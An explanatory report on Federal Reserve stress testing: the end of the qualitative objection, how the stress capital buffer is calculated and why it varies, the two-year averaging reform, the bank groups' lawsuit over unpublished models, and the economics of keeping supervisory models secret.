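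The Federal Reserve reported that banks' capital planning improved. In 2016 it found that most of the simpler banks met its expectations or came close, while many of the largest still fell short in identifying risks, questioning their own results and controlling the process. By 2018 a majority of the 18 banks under qualitative review met its expectations or came close (Federal Reserve, 2018). In 2019 it rejected no plans and said virtually all of the banks met expectations (Federal Reserve, 2019).

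However, the Federal Reserve was evaluating its own program. It also narrowed the 2018 review to fewer topics, so fewer findings that year may partly reflect less examination. There is also no comparison group of large banks that faced the same supervision without the threat of having their capital plans rejected.

How much work the threat of rejection created for banks is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2019) estimated that each large, complex bank spent 11,920 hours a year on records for its capital planning, and that removing the threat would save about 3,000 of them. That would leave 8,920 hours, exactly its estimate for the simpler banks that no longer faced the threat. The Federal Reserve therefore seems to have assumed that the two groups would end up alike rather than measured the saving. The estimate also covers only recordkeeping. Banks said the threat had led them to produce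 large amounts of documentation and many stress test models to avoid a public failure.

### How the power ended

The Federal Reserve gave up its power to reject plans for weak risk management in two main steps. In 2017 it exempted banks with less than $250 billion in assets and less than $75 billion in nonbank assets, unless they were of global systemic importance. It argued that most of them had improved so much that the burden of the review now outweighed its benefits. The exempt group included Santander, which had failed three years in a row and passed in 2018 on the quantitative assessment alone.

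In March 2019 the Fed's governors voted 4 to 1, with Lael Brainard against, to limit the qualitative objection further, according to RegReport's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won't use 'qualitative objection' in 2019* (2019). A bank became exempt once it had faced the review for four years and passed in the fourth. This immediately exempted 13 of the 18 banks still subject to the objection. The other five, all with overseas parents, remained subject to it for the time being, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed to Phase Out 'Qualitative Objection' Component of CCAR Process* (2019). From 2021 the Fed could no longer use it against any bank that had not failed in its fourth year. The stress capital buffer replaced the numerical objection in 2020.

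Banks' capital planning then became a matter for ordinary supervision. Under the arrangements the Federal Reserve described in 2019, examiners review capital planning throughout the year and compare practices across banks. They give each large bank separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bank with weak planning receives findings that it must address, and serious weaknesses can lead to a deficient rating or an enforcement action. The Federal Reserve also kept the authority to publicly order a bank to cut its payouts.

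Under this system, examiners can raise a problem as soon as they find it, without causing a sudden fall in the bank's share price. But the governors no longer have to announce a decision on every bank's planning each year, and a bank with weak planning does not automatically lose the right to raise its dividend.

Supervisors had pointed out some of Citigroup's weaknesses through ordinary channels, and the bank had not fixed them. It passed the year after its plan was publicly rejected, which suggests that the public threat added pressure. However, the US units of Santander and Deutsche Bank each failed three times, so a public rejection did not always bring quick repairs.

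## The stress capital buffer and why it moves from year to year

Since 2020, a bank that does badly in the stress test has faced a higher capital requirement instead of a rejected plan. The Federal Reserve calculates the stress capital buffer for each bank as

buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

and raises the answer to 2.5 percent if it is lower than that. The dividends are those the bank plans to pay on its common shares over four quarters.

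The hypothetical bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets starts the test with a CET1 ratio of 13.0 percent and falls to 9.8 percent, a drop of 3.2 points. If it plans to pay $6 billion in dividends, that adds 0.6 points to the drop, for a buffer of 3.8 percent. With the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank needs a CET1 ratio of 8.3 percent, or $83 billion of capital, plus a surcharge if it is globally systemically important. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer may keep operating, but the rules restrict its payouts to shareholders and some bonuses.

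The bank controls the dividend part. It can change its plans after it receives its preliminary buffer, and cutting the dividend by $2 billion would lower the buffer by 0.2 points. Some dividends don't affect the buffer, because the buffer has a minimum. A bank whose ratio falls by one point under stress can plan dividends of up to 1.5 percent of risk-weighted assets and still have the minimum buffer.

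In the June 2026 list of requirements, 14 of the 33 companies have the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Two of the 14, First Citizens and Synchrony, have it only because no stress test had yet set their buffers. The highest buffer is 11.5 percent, at Deutsche Bank's US holding company (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### How much buffers move, and why it matters

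The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* (2025), a proposal to make buffers steadier, found that a bank's buffer rose or fell by an average of 0.65 percentage points a year between 2020 and 2024. The average was 0.37 points for US global systemically important banks, 1.02 points for banks in Categories II and III, and 0.48 points for banks in Category IV, most of which take the test every other year. The 2.5 percent floor probably hides some movement, because a bank whose buffer would otherwise be 1.2 percent one year and 2.2 percent the next has a buffer of 2.5 percent in both.

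For the hypothetical bank, 0.65 points is $6.5 billion. To meet a higher requirement between June and October, the bank can retain profits, lend less, sell assets or issue shares. Issuing shares in a hurry is expensive because investors suspect that managers know of bad news and will buy only at a discount.

To avoid this, banks hold more capital than the rules require, and the extra amount is called a management buffer. The Federal Reserve argued in its proposal that steadier requirements would let banks hold smaller buffers and lend more. But it also cited research finding that banks with ample capital above their minimums are better able to keep lending in a downturn. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, also expects banks to hold smaller management buffers, but he considers that a drawback (Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*).

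### The bank's own business

A bank's stress capital buffer can change because its loans and earnings have changed. It can also change because the Federal Reserve has written a different scenario or changed its models, and those changes give supervisors no information about the bank.

Even then, lending more can either shrink or enlarge the buffer. Suppose the hypothetical bank's loans and net interest income both grow by a tenth. At the same loss rates, its provisions rise by $6.8 billion and its income by $9.5 billion, while its risk-weighted assets rise to $1,075 billion. Its CET1 ratio would then fall by 2.7 points under stress instead of 3.2, so its buffer would shrink. But if its operating costs also grow by a tenth, the ratio would fall by 3.8 points and the buffer would grow.

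The 2026 results showed the same pull in both directions after loan balances grew by around 10 percent in 2025 (Federal Reserve (2026)).

### The scenario

The combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and 1.8 in the 2025 test, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Banks are unlikely to have become that much safer in a year, and the comparison also reflects the 2025 changes to the models and the absence of most Category IV banks that year.

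The models barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so comparing those two years shows the other causes more clearly. Sixteen of the 22 banks in both tests would have had a larger fall in capital if the Federal Reserve had averaged the two results, according to Risk.net's *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, which means they did better in 2026 than in 2025. A common cause such as the scenario is more likely than 16 separate improvements. Interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario, which raised banks' interest income but reduced their gains on bonds.

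The Federal Reserve breaks down the change from 2025 to 2026 by loan losses, bond gains and interest income, not by cause, so its figure for loan losses combines the effects of loan growth and a harsher scenario.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed additional scenario guides for share prices, bond yields, commercial property prices and other variables, which would limit the size of the shocks that staff can choose. The guides should reduce the year-to-year changes in the buffer that come from the scenario, although the Federal Reserve acknowledged that banks might use the extra predictability to arrange their portfolios for a lower requirement (Federal Reserve, 2025).

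### The models, and the old practice of phasing in changes

Under its old policy, the Federal Reserve phased in important model changes over two years. If a new model raised a hypothetical bank's fall in capital from 3.2 to 4.2 percentage points, the test would use 3.7 in the first year.

The policy covered only changes to models. If a new scenario increased the projected fall in the capital ratio by the same amount, the full percentage point would go into the buffer at once.

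When the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, it also proposed ending its separate policy of phasing in model changes. Averaging already spreads the effect of a model change over two years. If a new model raises a bank's result from 3.2 to 4.2 points, averaging alone puts the buffer at 3.7 in the first year and 4.2 in the second. Under both policies, the buffer would be 3.45 in the first year, 3.95 in the second and 4.2 in the third.

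The old policy gave some protection to Category IV banks that take the test every other year, but the replacement does not. These banks have no result from the previous year to average, so a new model would affect their buffers in full immediately.

### The 2025 model changes

Barr voted against the new models the Federal Reserve proposed in October 2025. He said the changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by roughly one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test. That is about $115 billion of capital. Because this estimate holds the banks and scenario constant, it is the clearest measure of how much a change of models alone can move the results.

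Barr listed several causes. The corporate loan model estimates the chance of default less conservatively, the market shock assumes that banks can sell or hedge positions sooner, and operational losses no longer rise when the economy worsens. The mortgage model also drops regional differences in losses. Suppose a bank has lent $75,000 against each of many $100,000 houses. If prices fall by 30 percent everywhere, each house is worth $70,000 and the bank loses $5,000 on every default. If prices fall by 20 percent in half the country and 40 percent in the other half, the bank loses nothing on defaults in the first half and $15,000 on each default in the second. If each half has the same number of defaults, the average loss is $7,500, even though the national fall in prices is still 30 percent.

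For the hypothetical bank, a one-point improvement would cut the buffer from 3.8 to 2.8 percent and free $10 billion of capital. Across all banks, required capital would fall by less than $115 billion, because a buffer already at the 2.5 percent floor cannot go lower. The new models would still help banks at the floor in a harsher year by keeping their buffers from rising.

According to the proposal, the new income models would largely offset the milder loss models. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new models would rely on the industry's own estimates of non-interest income and expenses, which would give banks a reason to make their estimates more optimistic. If the models use an industry-wide figure, this incentive is weaker than in the EU's test. If a bank with a tenth of the industry's fee income raised its estimate by 5 percent, the total would rise by only 0.5 percent,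 and its competitors would share the benefit. But if every bank raised its estimate by 5 percent, the total would rise by 5 percent, and the supervisor would have no independent figure to compare it with.

The evidence for the offset is also limited. Barr pointed out that the Federal Reserve had measured the effect of the model changes on capital only for the 2024 and 2025 tests. Two sets of errors that cancel in those scenarios might not cancel in a different kind of recession. They might not cancel at every bank either, since a card lender could gain from milder loss models while a bank that relies on fees loses from a stricter income model.

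The overhaul's final effect on capital depends partly on a model of non-interest income that the Federal Reserve has yet to settle. When it finalized the overhaul on 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve said the changes would not materially affect total capital requirements. On the same day it asked for comments on a revised version of the model, meant to better reflect how different types of bank earn money. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the comment period runs for 60 days after publication. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks' projected non-interest income was $995 billion. A model that projected 5 percent more would add about $50 billion to their capital before tax, or 0.4 percentage points.

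### The freeze until 2027

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep existing buffers until 2027, so banks' requirements no longer depended on the 2026 test. The table compares some of these buffers with the falls in capital that the 2026 test projected, before adding any dividends.

| Bank | Buffer in force | Fall in CET1 ratio, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank's US holding company | 11.5% | 8.2 points |
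| Capital One | 4.5% | 3.3 points |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.3% | 2.5 points |
| Citigroup | 3.6% | 2.9 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.4% | 2.9 points |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2.5% | 2.0 points |
| First Citizens | 2.5% | 4.5 points |

Under the formula, First Citizens would have needed a buffer of at least 4.5 percent. Deutsche Bank's US company may be holding a larger buffer than its latest result requires, depending on its dividends. Eight other banks, including Citizens and the US companies of HSBC and Santander, have buffers based on the 2024 test, which started from their balance sheets at the end of 2023.

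The Federal Reserve will not begin averaging until 2028, so that only models that have been through public comment enter the calculation, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (2026). The 2027 buffers will therefore come from a single test that reflects new models, a new scenario and two or three years of change in each bank's business, so some banks could see unusually large moves just before averaging begins.

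### Averaging two tests

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average the falls in capital from a bank's two most recent annual tests, if the bank took both. Under the 2025 proposal, it would then add the latest planned dividends and apply the floor last. Suppose the hypothetical bank's ratio falls by 3.2 points in one test and 2.2 in the next. The average is 2.7 points, and adding 0.6 for dividends gives a buffer of 3.3 percent. Using only the latest test would give 2.8 percent. If the following test also shows a fall of 2.2 points, the buffer drops to 2.8 percent a year later. The bank's requirement therefore falls by $5 billion in each of two years instead of $10 billion in one.

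How much this steadies the buffer depends on the pattern of the results. The yearly change in a two-year average is

(this year's result − the result two years ago) ÷ 2

If results vary at random from year to year, averaging two years of them halves the typical change. If they alternate between 3.2 and 2.2 percent, the average stays the same. But if a bank's result rises steadily by half a point a year, the average rises at the same rate, with a delay.

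The Federal Reserve recalculated past buffers under several methods:

| Method | Average buffer | Average yearly change | Average age of data when the buffer takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, effective in October | 3.88% | 0.65 points | 11 months |
| Two tests, effective in January (the proposal) | 3.82% | 0.54 points | 18 months |
| Three tests, effective in October | 3.74% | 0.39 points | 21 months |
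| Two tests for increases, one for decreases, effective in January | 3.73% | 0.54 points | 18 months |

Gibson, Lindo and colleagues (2025) told the Federal Reserve's governors in *Proposed rule to reduce the volatility of the stress capital buffer requirement* that averaging the results of two consecutive tests reduced the buffer's yearly change by 17 percent overall and by 44 percent for the largest US banks. Banks in Category IV gained little because most of them have no consecutive results to average. The Federal Reserve now says the whole overhaul will cut volatility by about 50 percent. That is much more than the 2025 estimate for averaging alone, so the new figure relies on other changes, such as more predictable scenarios, which banks have yet to experience.

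Averaging two years' results also lowers the average buffer slightly because of the 2.5 percent floor. Suppose a bank's results, including dividends, are 1.0 percent one year and 3.6 percent the next. Applying the floor to each year separately gives buffers of 2.5 and 3.6 percent, which average 3.05 percent. Averaging the results first gives 2.3 percent, which the floor raises to 2.5 percent.

Some banks preferred averaging only when their results got worse, so that a better result would lower their buffer immediately. The Federal Reserve rejected this in its proposal because it would lower the average buffer further and leave banks somewhat less able to absorb losses.

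### When a bank's risk rises fast

The main drawback of averaging is that the requirement responds more slowly when a bank takes more risk. Suppose the hypothetical bank expands quickly into risky lending, and its projected fall in capital rises from 2.2 to 4.2 points in a year. Based on the latest test alone, its buffer would be 4.8 percent. The two-year average is 3.2 points, so its buffer is 3.8 percent, and it could enter a recession that year with $10 billion less capital than the latest result would require.

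The 2025 proposals would add to the delay by moving the start of the test from December to the preceding September and the buffer's effective date from October to the following January. A buffer taking effect in January 2029 would then be based on balance sheets from September 2027 and September 2026, which would be 15 and 27 months old.

There is an exception for what the rules call a material change, such as a merger. The Federal Reserve can then recalculate the buffer, and under the proposal it would use only the new result. This helps with a sudden acquisition, but it is less certain to catch a bank that lends more and more to riskier borrowers, because someone has to decide that the growth is a material change.

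Category IV banks have some choice over when they take the test. In a year when the test is optional, a bank can stay out and keep the capital decline from its last test if it expects a bad result, or volunteer and get half the benefit through averaging if it expects a good one. Either choice leaves the bank with a lower requirement than it would otherwise have, so the banks that volunteer will tend to be those whose results are improving.

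The governors approved the final rules by 6 votes to 1, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr said the changes could leave the Federal Reserve relying on a test that could no longer assess the largest banks' capital effectively. Christopher Appel, who was listed as a Federal Reserve staff contact for the averaging proposal and now works at the advocacy group Better Markets, argued that the Federal Reserve should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then change scenarios and models without changing any bank's requirement, but they would need another way to make a bank with large projected losses hold more capital.

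## The banks' lawsuit over unpublished models

Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's stress test results have set binding capital requirements, so changes to its scenarios and models raise more legal questions than they would if the test only informed supervisors. In December 2024, five business groups sued the Federal Reserve for setting those requirements with models it had never fully published or opened to public comment. They dropped the case, *Bank Policy Institute v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, in December 2026, after the Federal Reserve had changed its rules, and no court decided whether the old system was legal.

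### Rules and adjudications

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how US federal agencies make decisions, and the procedure depends on the kind of decision. A rule sets law or policy for the future, usually for everyone in a certain position, such as the Federal Reserve's requirement that every large bank hold CET1 capital of at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. An adjudication decides the case of a particular party, such as when the Federal Reserve turns down one bank's application to buy another.

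To adopt a rule that creates legal duties, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and publish the final rule. In an adjudication the agency doesn't have to consult the public, but the party can normally learn which standard applies to it and argue about the facts of its own case.

A requirement for a single company's future conduct can be a rule rather than an adjudication, because the APA's definition of a rule covers statements of "general or particular applicability". An adjudication can also apply a rule, as when a tax office works out each person's bill separately using tax rates that apply to everyone.

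### The complaint

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose publishing its models, inviting comment on the models and scenarios, and averaging test results over two years. It cited "the evolving legal landscape" at a time when courts were deferring less to agencies, according to American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit*.

The groups sued the next day anyway. The plaintiffs were the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Bankers League. The two Ohio groups are based in Columbus, which allowed the plaintiffs to file in federal court in the Southern District of Ohio.

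In the Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), the groups said they supported stress tests and the buffer, and that the announced changes might address "some if not all" of their concerns. They sued before seeing the changes because plaintiffs generally have six years to challenge a federal agency's action, and the Federal Reserve had published its policies on scenarios and models in February 2019.

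The groups mainly argued that the models and scenarios were rules, because the Federal Reserve used them to determine how much capital a bank had to hold. They also called the models secret law. The APA requires agencies to publish rules that apply generally, and the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires fair notice of what the law demands. Operational losses made up 22 percent of all projected losses in the 2024 test. But the Federal Reserve published only the total for all banks, so a bank could not see how much of its buffer came from these losses or check the calculation.

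Finally, the groups argued that the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2019 and 2020 were "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for decisions without adequate reasons. When commenters on the 2020 buffer rule asked for the models, the Federal Reserve replied that its methodology "was not part of the proposal". A court could have accepted this claim even if it thought the models were not rules. That ruling would have been a smaller victory because the Federal Reserve might still have kept the models secret by giving better reasons.

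### The Federal Reserve's defense

The Federal Reserve answered that it could set a capital requirement for an individual bank as part of its supervision, without making a rule. According to American Banker's *Fed defends stress test authority even as it explores changes*, the Fed relied on the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 and the Home Owners' Loan Act of 1933. The 1983 law lets a regulator set a minimum amount of capital for a bank in light of that bank's circumstances.

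According to a Bank Policy Institute blog post quoted by the trade news site Banking Dive, the Federal Reserve's defense was that it set buffers through case-by-case adjudications in which it could "establish, change, or ignore" its models and scenarios as it chose. This description comes from an opponent and is probably unflattering.

The defense has some support. Each buffer depends on the bank's own loans, trading positions and income. A bank can also ask the governors to reconsider its buffer based on facts about its own business, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did successfully. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court left agencies wide discretion to develop policy through individual decisions instead of general rules.

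### Which side had the better argument

Even if setting each bank's buffer is an adjudication, the model behind it can still be a rule. The Federal Reserve's policy is to apply the same models to every bank, so a bank's circumstances enter a common formula as data, much as a person's income enters a tax calculation. A bank can point out a one-off expense in its accounts, but it can't use its own equation for credit card losses.

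Regulators have to propose changes to the ordinary capital rules and take comments, but under the old system the Federal Reserve could change its stress test model without asking anyone, even if the effect on required capital was similar. The hypothetical bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets has $350 billion of business loans and needs a CET1 ratio of 8.3 percent. If regulators raised the risk weight on business loans from 100 to 110 percent, its risk-weighted assets would rise by $35 billion and it would need about $2.9 billion more capital. If the Federal Reserve changed its model so that the projected loss rate on the same loans rose by 0.8 percentage points, projected losses and the bank's buffer would each rise by $2.8 billion.

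The 2020 rule made the models look more like rules. Before it, the Federal Reserve's governors decided whether to accept each bank's capital plan. Since then, a formula has turned each bank's test result into a standing capital requirement, backed by automatic limits on payouts. The Federal Reserve took comments on the formula, but the formula uses the lowest projected capital ratio, and banks could not work out how the Federal Reserve would calculate that ratio.

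The Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025) relies on two cases from the federal appeals court in Washington. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a model of how chemicals spread through groundwater to decide whether a company's waste should still count as hazardous. The court held that the model was a rule and needed notice and comment. In *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980), the court reached the same conclusion about a new Labor Department method for calculating unemployment rates, which determined how much job-program money each area received.

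*McLouth* is the closer match, because the agency was deciding about one company's waste using a model it also applied to other companies. The groups argued that their case was even stronger, because the stress test models led directly to legal obligations. Both precedents are persuasive authority for courts in Ohio but don't bind them.

*Chenery* gives the Federal Reserve only limited support. An agency that develops policy case by case normally explains the policy in its decisions, so the next company can learn from them. The Federal Reserve told each bank its result without publishing the equations that produced it.

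The groups also made a weaker argument, based on a 2018 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. The court had counted an agency's own view that a policy should go through notice and comment as evidence that the policy was a rule, and the groups treated the December 2024 announcement as a similar admission. But an agency can invite comments because it finds them useful or wants to avoid a lawsuit, without conceding that the law requires them. If courts treated every such offer as an admission, agencies would have a reason not to invite comments.

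The banks have a harder case against the scenarios than against the models. The scenarios also apply to many banks at once, but the Federal Reserve already published them before each test, so the secrecy claim did not apply to them. The Federal Reserve could also argue that a full comment period every year would make the scenarios out of date.

The groups later accepted part of this point. In their 2026 comment letter, the Bank Policy Institute and the other associations proposed a 15-day comment period for the scenarios. They said this would ordinarily be too short but would usually be enough once the models and the guides for writing scenarios were public.

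Overall, the groups had the better argument about the models. The 1983 law supports the Federal Reserve's power to set a requirement for an individual bank, but the agency needs some other justification for skipping notice and comment on a model it applies across banks.

### From the first motion to the withdrawal

On 21 March 2025 the groups asked Judge Algenon Marbley for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They wanted it by 31 October, in time for the Federal Reserve to change its methods before the 2026 test. They also asked him to throw out the 2020 rule and forbid the Federal Reserve from enforcing buffers after October 2026 unless the models and scenarios had gone through notice and comment.

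If the Federal Reserve had missed the deadline and replaced the buffer with the fixed 2.5 percent that smaller banks hold, the hypothetical bank's buffer would have fallen from 3.8 to 2.5 percent, freeing $13 billion of capital. That would have been a drastic outcome, given that the plaintiffs said they did not want to disrupt capital requirements.

The Federal Reserve proposed averaging test results on 17 April, and on 29 April it asked for summary judgment in its own favor, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, co-plaintiffs file joint motion with Federal Reserve to stay proceedings* (2025). Less than four weeks later the two sides asked the judge to pause the case. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Joint Motion To Stay Proceedings* (2025), they told him what the Federal Reserve expected to do by 30 September 2025:

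- publish the models in full;
- take comments on the models and scenarios for the 2026 test;
- propose taking comments on the scenarios every year and on material model changes before using them;
- propose objective standards for writing the scenarios.

Judge Marbley agreed on 27 May to pause the case until 1 August. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, 2025), he explained that the pause would save the court's time, and he expressed no view on the merits. He also set dates for the remaining briefs in case the talks failed, so neither side gave up its legal position.

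The judge extended the pause on 31 July (ABA Banking Journal, *Court grants extension of pause in stress test lawsuit*, 2025). The Federal Reserve then missed its 30 September target. The next day, both sides asked to move the new deadline from 15 October to 12 November, and the plaintiffs said the Federal Reserve had acknowledged that "more work remains" (ABA Banking Journal, *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit*, 2025). The Federal Reserve published the models later in October.

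While the case was on hold, the groups incorporated their complaint and brief into their February 2026 comment letter. This put their legal claims on the record in case they later wanted to challenge the final rules.

In October 2026, banks still had buffers from models that had never gone through notice and comment, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the existing requirements until 2027. The groups had asked the judge to forbid this, but by then the Federal Reserve had finalized its new rules, and the groups did not press for a ruling.

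The bank groups told the court on 3 December 2026 that they were dropping the lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They said the Federal Reserve now disclosed its models' equations, variables and coefficients for comment before the test, and that averaging had reduced the swings in requirements (中财网, a Chinese financial news site, 2026, *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*). They could still sue over the 2026 rules, but claims against the 2019 and 2020 decisions would probably be too late because the six-year limit has passed.

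### What the ending means for other agencies

Without a judgment, the Federal Reserve's commitment to invite comments rests on its own rules. It must follow them while they are in force but can amend them through another round of notice and comment. If a court had held that the APA itself requires the Federal Reserve to invite comments on its models, the Federal Reserve could not have removed that duty by changing its rules.

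The associations argue that the Federal Reserve must take comments on every model change, not only on material ones. The answer depends on whether the models are rules. If they are, the associations are largely right, because an agency normally has to amend a rule through the same process it used to make it, with exceptions for trivial corrections and emergencies. If the Federal Reserve is inviting comments by choice, it can decide which changes are important enough to need them.

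A negotiated ending also leaves out people who are not parties to the case. The advocacy group Better Markets objected in *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025) that publishing the models would weaken the tests. By May 2025, both the Federal Reserve and the industry it regulates supported publication, so nobody in the case was still arguing for secrecy. Opponents could still comment on the proposals.

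A ruling against the Federal Reserve would have been a warning to other agencies that courts will apply *McLouth* to bank supervision, where regulators have long worked largely in private. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, so its wider effect would have depended on an appeal. The Bank Policy Institute warned that a ruling for the Federal Reserve could let it change policy through individual decisions instead of rules open to comment. Agencies with similar statutes might then have tried to do the same. Because the lawsuit was withdrawn, the older cases remain the best guide.

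Under those cases, an agency's legal risk is greatest when it applies one unpublished model to many companies and the output determines what each must do. The risk is much lower if the output only helps the agency decide whom to examine. For example, the US tax authority uses a secret formula to select tax returns for audit, but a taxpayer owes more only if the audit finds an error.

An agency can also treat its model as a starting point and let each company argue that the model is wrong in its case. The court in *McLouth* ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency partly because the agency had not been open to such arguments. This is slower, because the agency may have to defend the same model in every case, and it would be hard to combine with the Federal Reserve's policy of treating all banks alike.

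## Should supervisors publish their models?

The banks argued in their lawsuit that the law required the Federal Reserve to publish its models. Apart from the legal question, economists and the Federal Reserve's own governors disagree about whether publication makes the stress test better. A bank that knows the models can plan its capital and point out mistakes, but it can also look for loans whose losses the models underestimate.

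### From an appendix to full documentation

Daniel Tarullo gave the standard defense of secrecy in 2016, when he was a governor. With full disclosure, he said, banks would "game the system" by choosing portfolios that suited the model's parameters and taking risks the test measured badly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). At the time, the Federal Reserve described its models only in outline, but it has since published much more (Federal Reserve, 2025):

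| Stage | Models | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2018 | A broad description in an appendix to each year's results | The final scenario each year and, from 2013, the general approach to writing it |
| From 2019 | Some equations, the key variables, and loss rates for hypothetical loan portfolios | A formula for house prices as well |
| October 2025 | Every equation, variable and coefficient, with assumptions, limitations and rejected alternatives | A draft for public comment |
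| Rule of 30 September 2026 | Public comment each year on material changes | Public comment each year |

The 2019 disclosures gave a bank a rough idea of how the Federal Reserve would treat a typical group of loans. The 2025 documents cover 21 component models and give the official formulas, so a bank can estimate the loss on a loan under a given scenario before it lends. Under the 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish such documentation every year and respond to substantive comments on a material model change before implementing it.

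The governors adopted the final rule by 6 votes to 1; it is largely similar to the proposal and also settles which models the Federal Reserve will use in 2027 (TNOnline). Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, said beforehand that two new provisions came from public comments (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*).

### How secrecy deters bad loans and good ones

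In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), Leitner and Williams present what they believe is the first formal model of whether supervisors should publish their models. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The supervisor has only a rough estimate, which represents the output of its stress test model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it does not bear the full social cost of a failure, but the supervisor wants the bank to hold that asset only if it would be worth enough in a crisis.

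A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. With the risky asset, it passes only if the supervisor's estimate is above a threshold. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

If the supervisor reveals its estimate, the bank takes the risky asset whenever it would pass, even if it knows that the estimate is far too high. If the supervisor keeps the estimate secret, the bank takes the risky asset only if

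chance of passing × gain from the asset ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing

The bank knows that a sounder asset is more likely to pass, so it avoids the worst ones. But if failing is expensive, it also avoids some good ones.

In an invented example, a bank can make three loans and would gain $10 million from each:

| Loan | Benefit to society | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | $6 million | 75% |
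| Middling | $3 million | 60% |
| Dangerous | −$8 million | 25% |

If the supervisor publishes its model, the bank makes every loan that will pass. The expected benefit to society is 0.75 × 6 + 0.60 × 3 − 0.25 × 8, or $4.3 million. If the model is secret, the outcome depends on what failing costs the bank:

| Cost of failing | Lowest chance of passing the bank accepts | Loans it makes | Expected benefit |
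|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | Sound and middling | $6.3 million |
| $20 million | 67% | Sound | $4.5 million |
| $40 million | 80% | None | $0 |

Secrecy works best in this example when failing the test costs the bank $10 million, because the bank then avoids only the dangerous loan. If failing costs $40 million, the bank makes no loans, and publication is better.

The supervisor can also encourage a bank that fears failing by making the test easier. Suppose an easier test raises the three chances of passing to 95, 85 and 60 percent. The bank that would lose $40 million by failing now makes the sound and middling loans, for an expected benefit of $8.25 million, which is more than publishing the model achieves with either test. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the supervisor can set the threshold freely for a bank.

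This result no longer holds if the supervisor has to apply one threshold to very different banks. In an extreme case, half the banks don't mind failing the test and the other half fear it so much that they make no risky loans. While the model is secret, the first half try every loan, as they would if they knew the model, and the second half contribute nothing, so the average benefit in the example would be $2.15 million per bank. Publication would bring the cautious banks up to the same $4.3 million as the others and double the average.

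The Federal Reserve is closer to this case, since it uses the same models and formula for every bank. A bad projection also affects some banks more than others, because a somewhat larger projected loss does not matter to a bank whose calculated requirement is well below the 2.5 percent floor. However, since 2020 a bad result has raised a bank's capital requirement gradually instead of causing the bank to fail the test, so banks have less reason to avoid good loans out of fear. The theory therefore offers arguments for and against publication but does not settle the question.

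There is also little direct evidence of how much sound lending is prevented by keeping the models secret. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study finding that banks cut mortgage lending when they were unsure about new mortgage rules. That supports the idea that uncertainty holds banks back, but the study didn't measure the effect of the stress test.

Supervisors can also reveal part of what they know. For example, a supervisor could promise to announce whenever its model gives an asset an especially high value. If it says nothing about an asset, banks infer that the estimate is lower and become more careful. But banks will buy the announced assets even when their own information is unfavorable. In the journal version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or a capital shortfall costs them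 little.

The 2019 disclosures were partial in a different way, and Leitner and Williams warn that they could have made banks more alike. A bank had a reason to prefer loans resembling those in the Federal Reserve's hypothetical portfolios, because it could predict its result on them but not on more unusual loans.

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) already tied capital requirements to a stress test, and the law required it to publish its model. OFHEO, which Congress created in 1992, regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. In mid-2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans.

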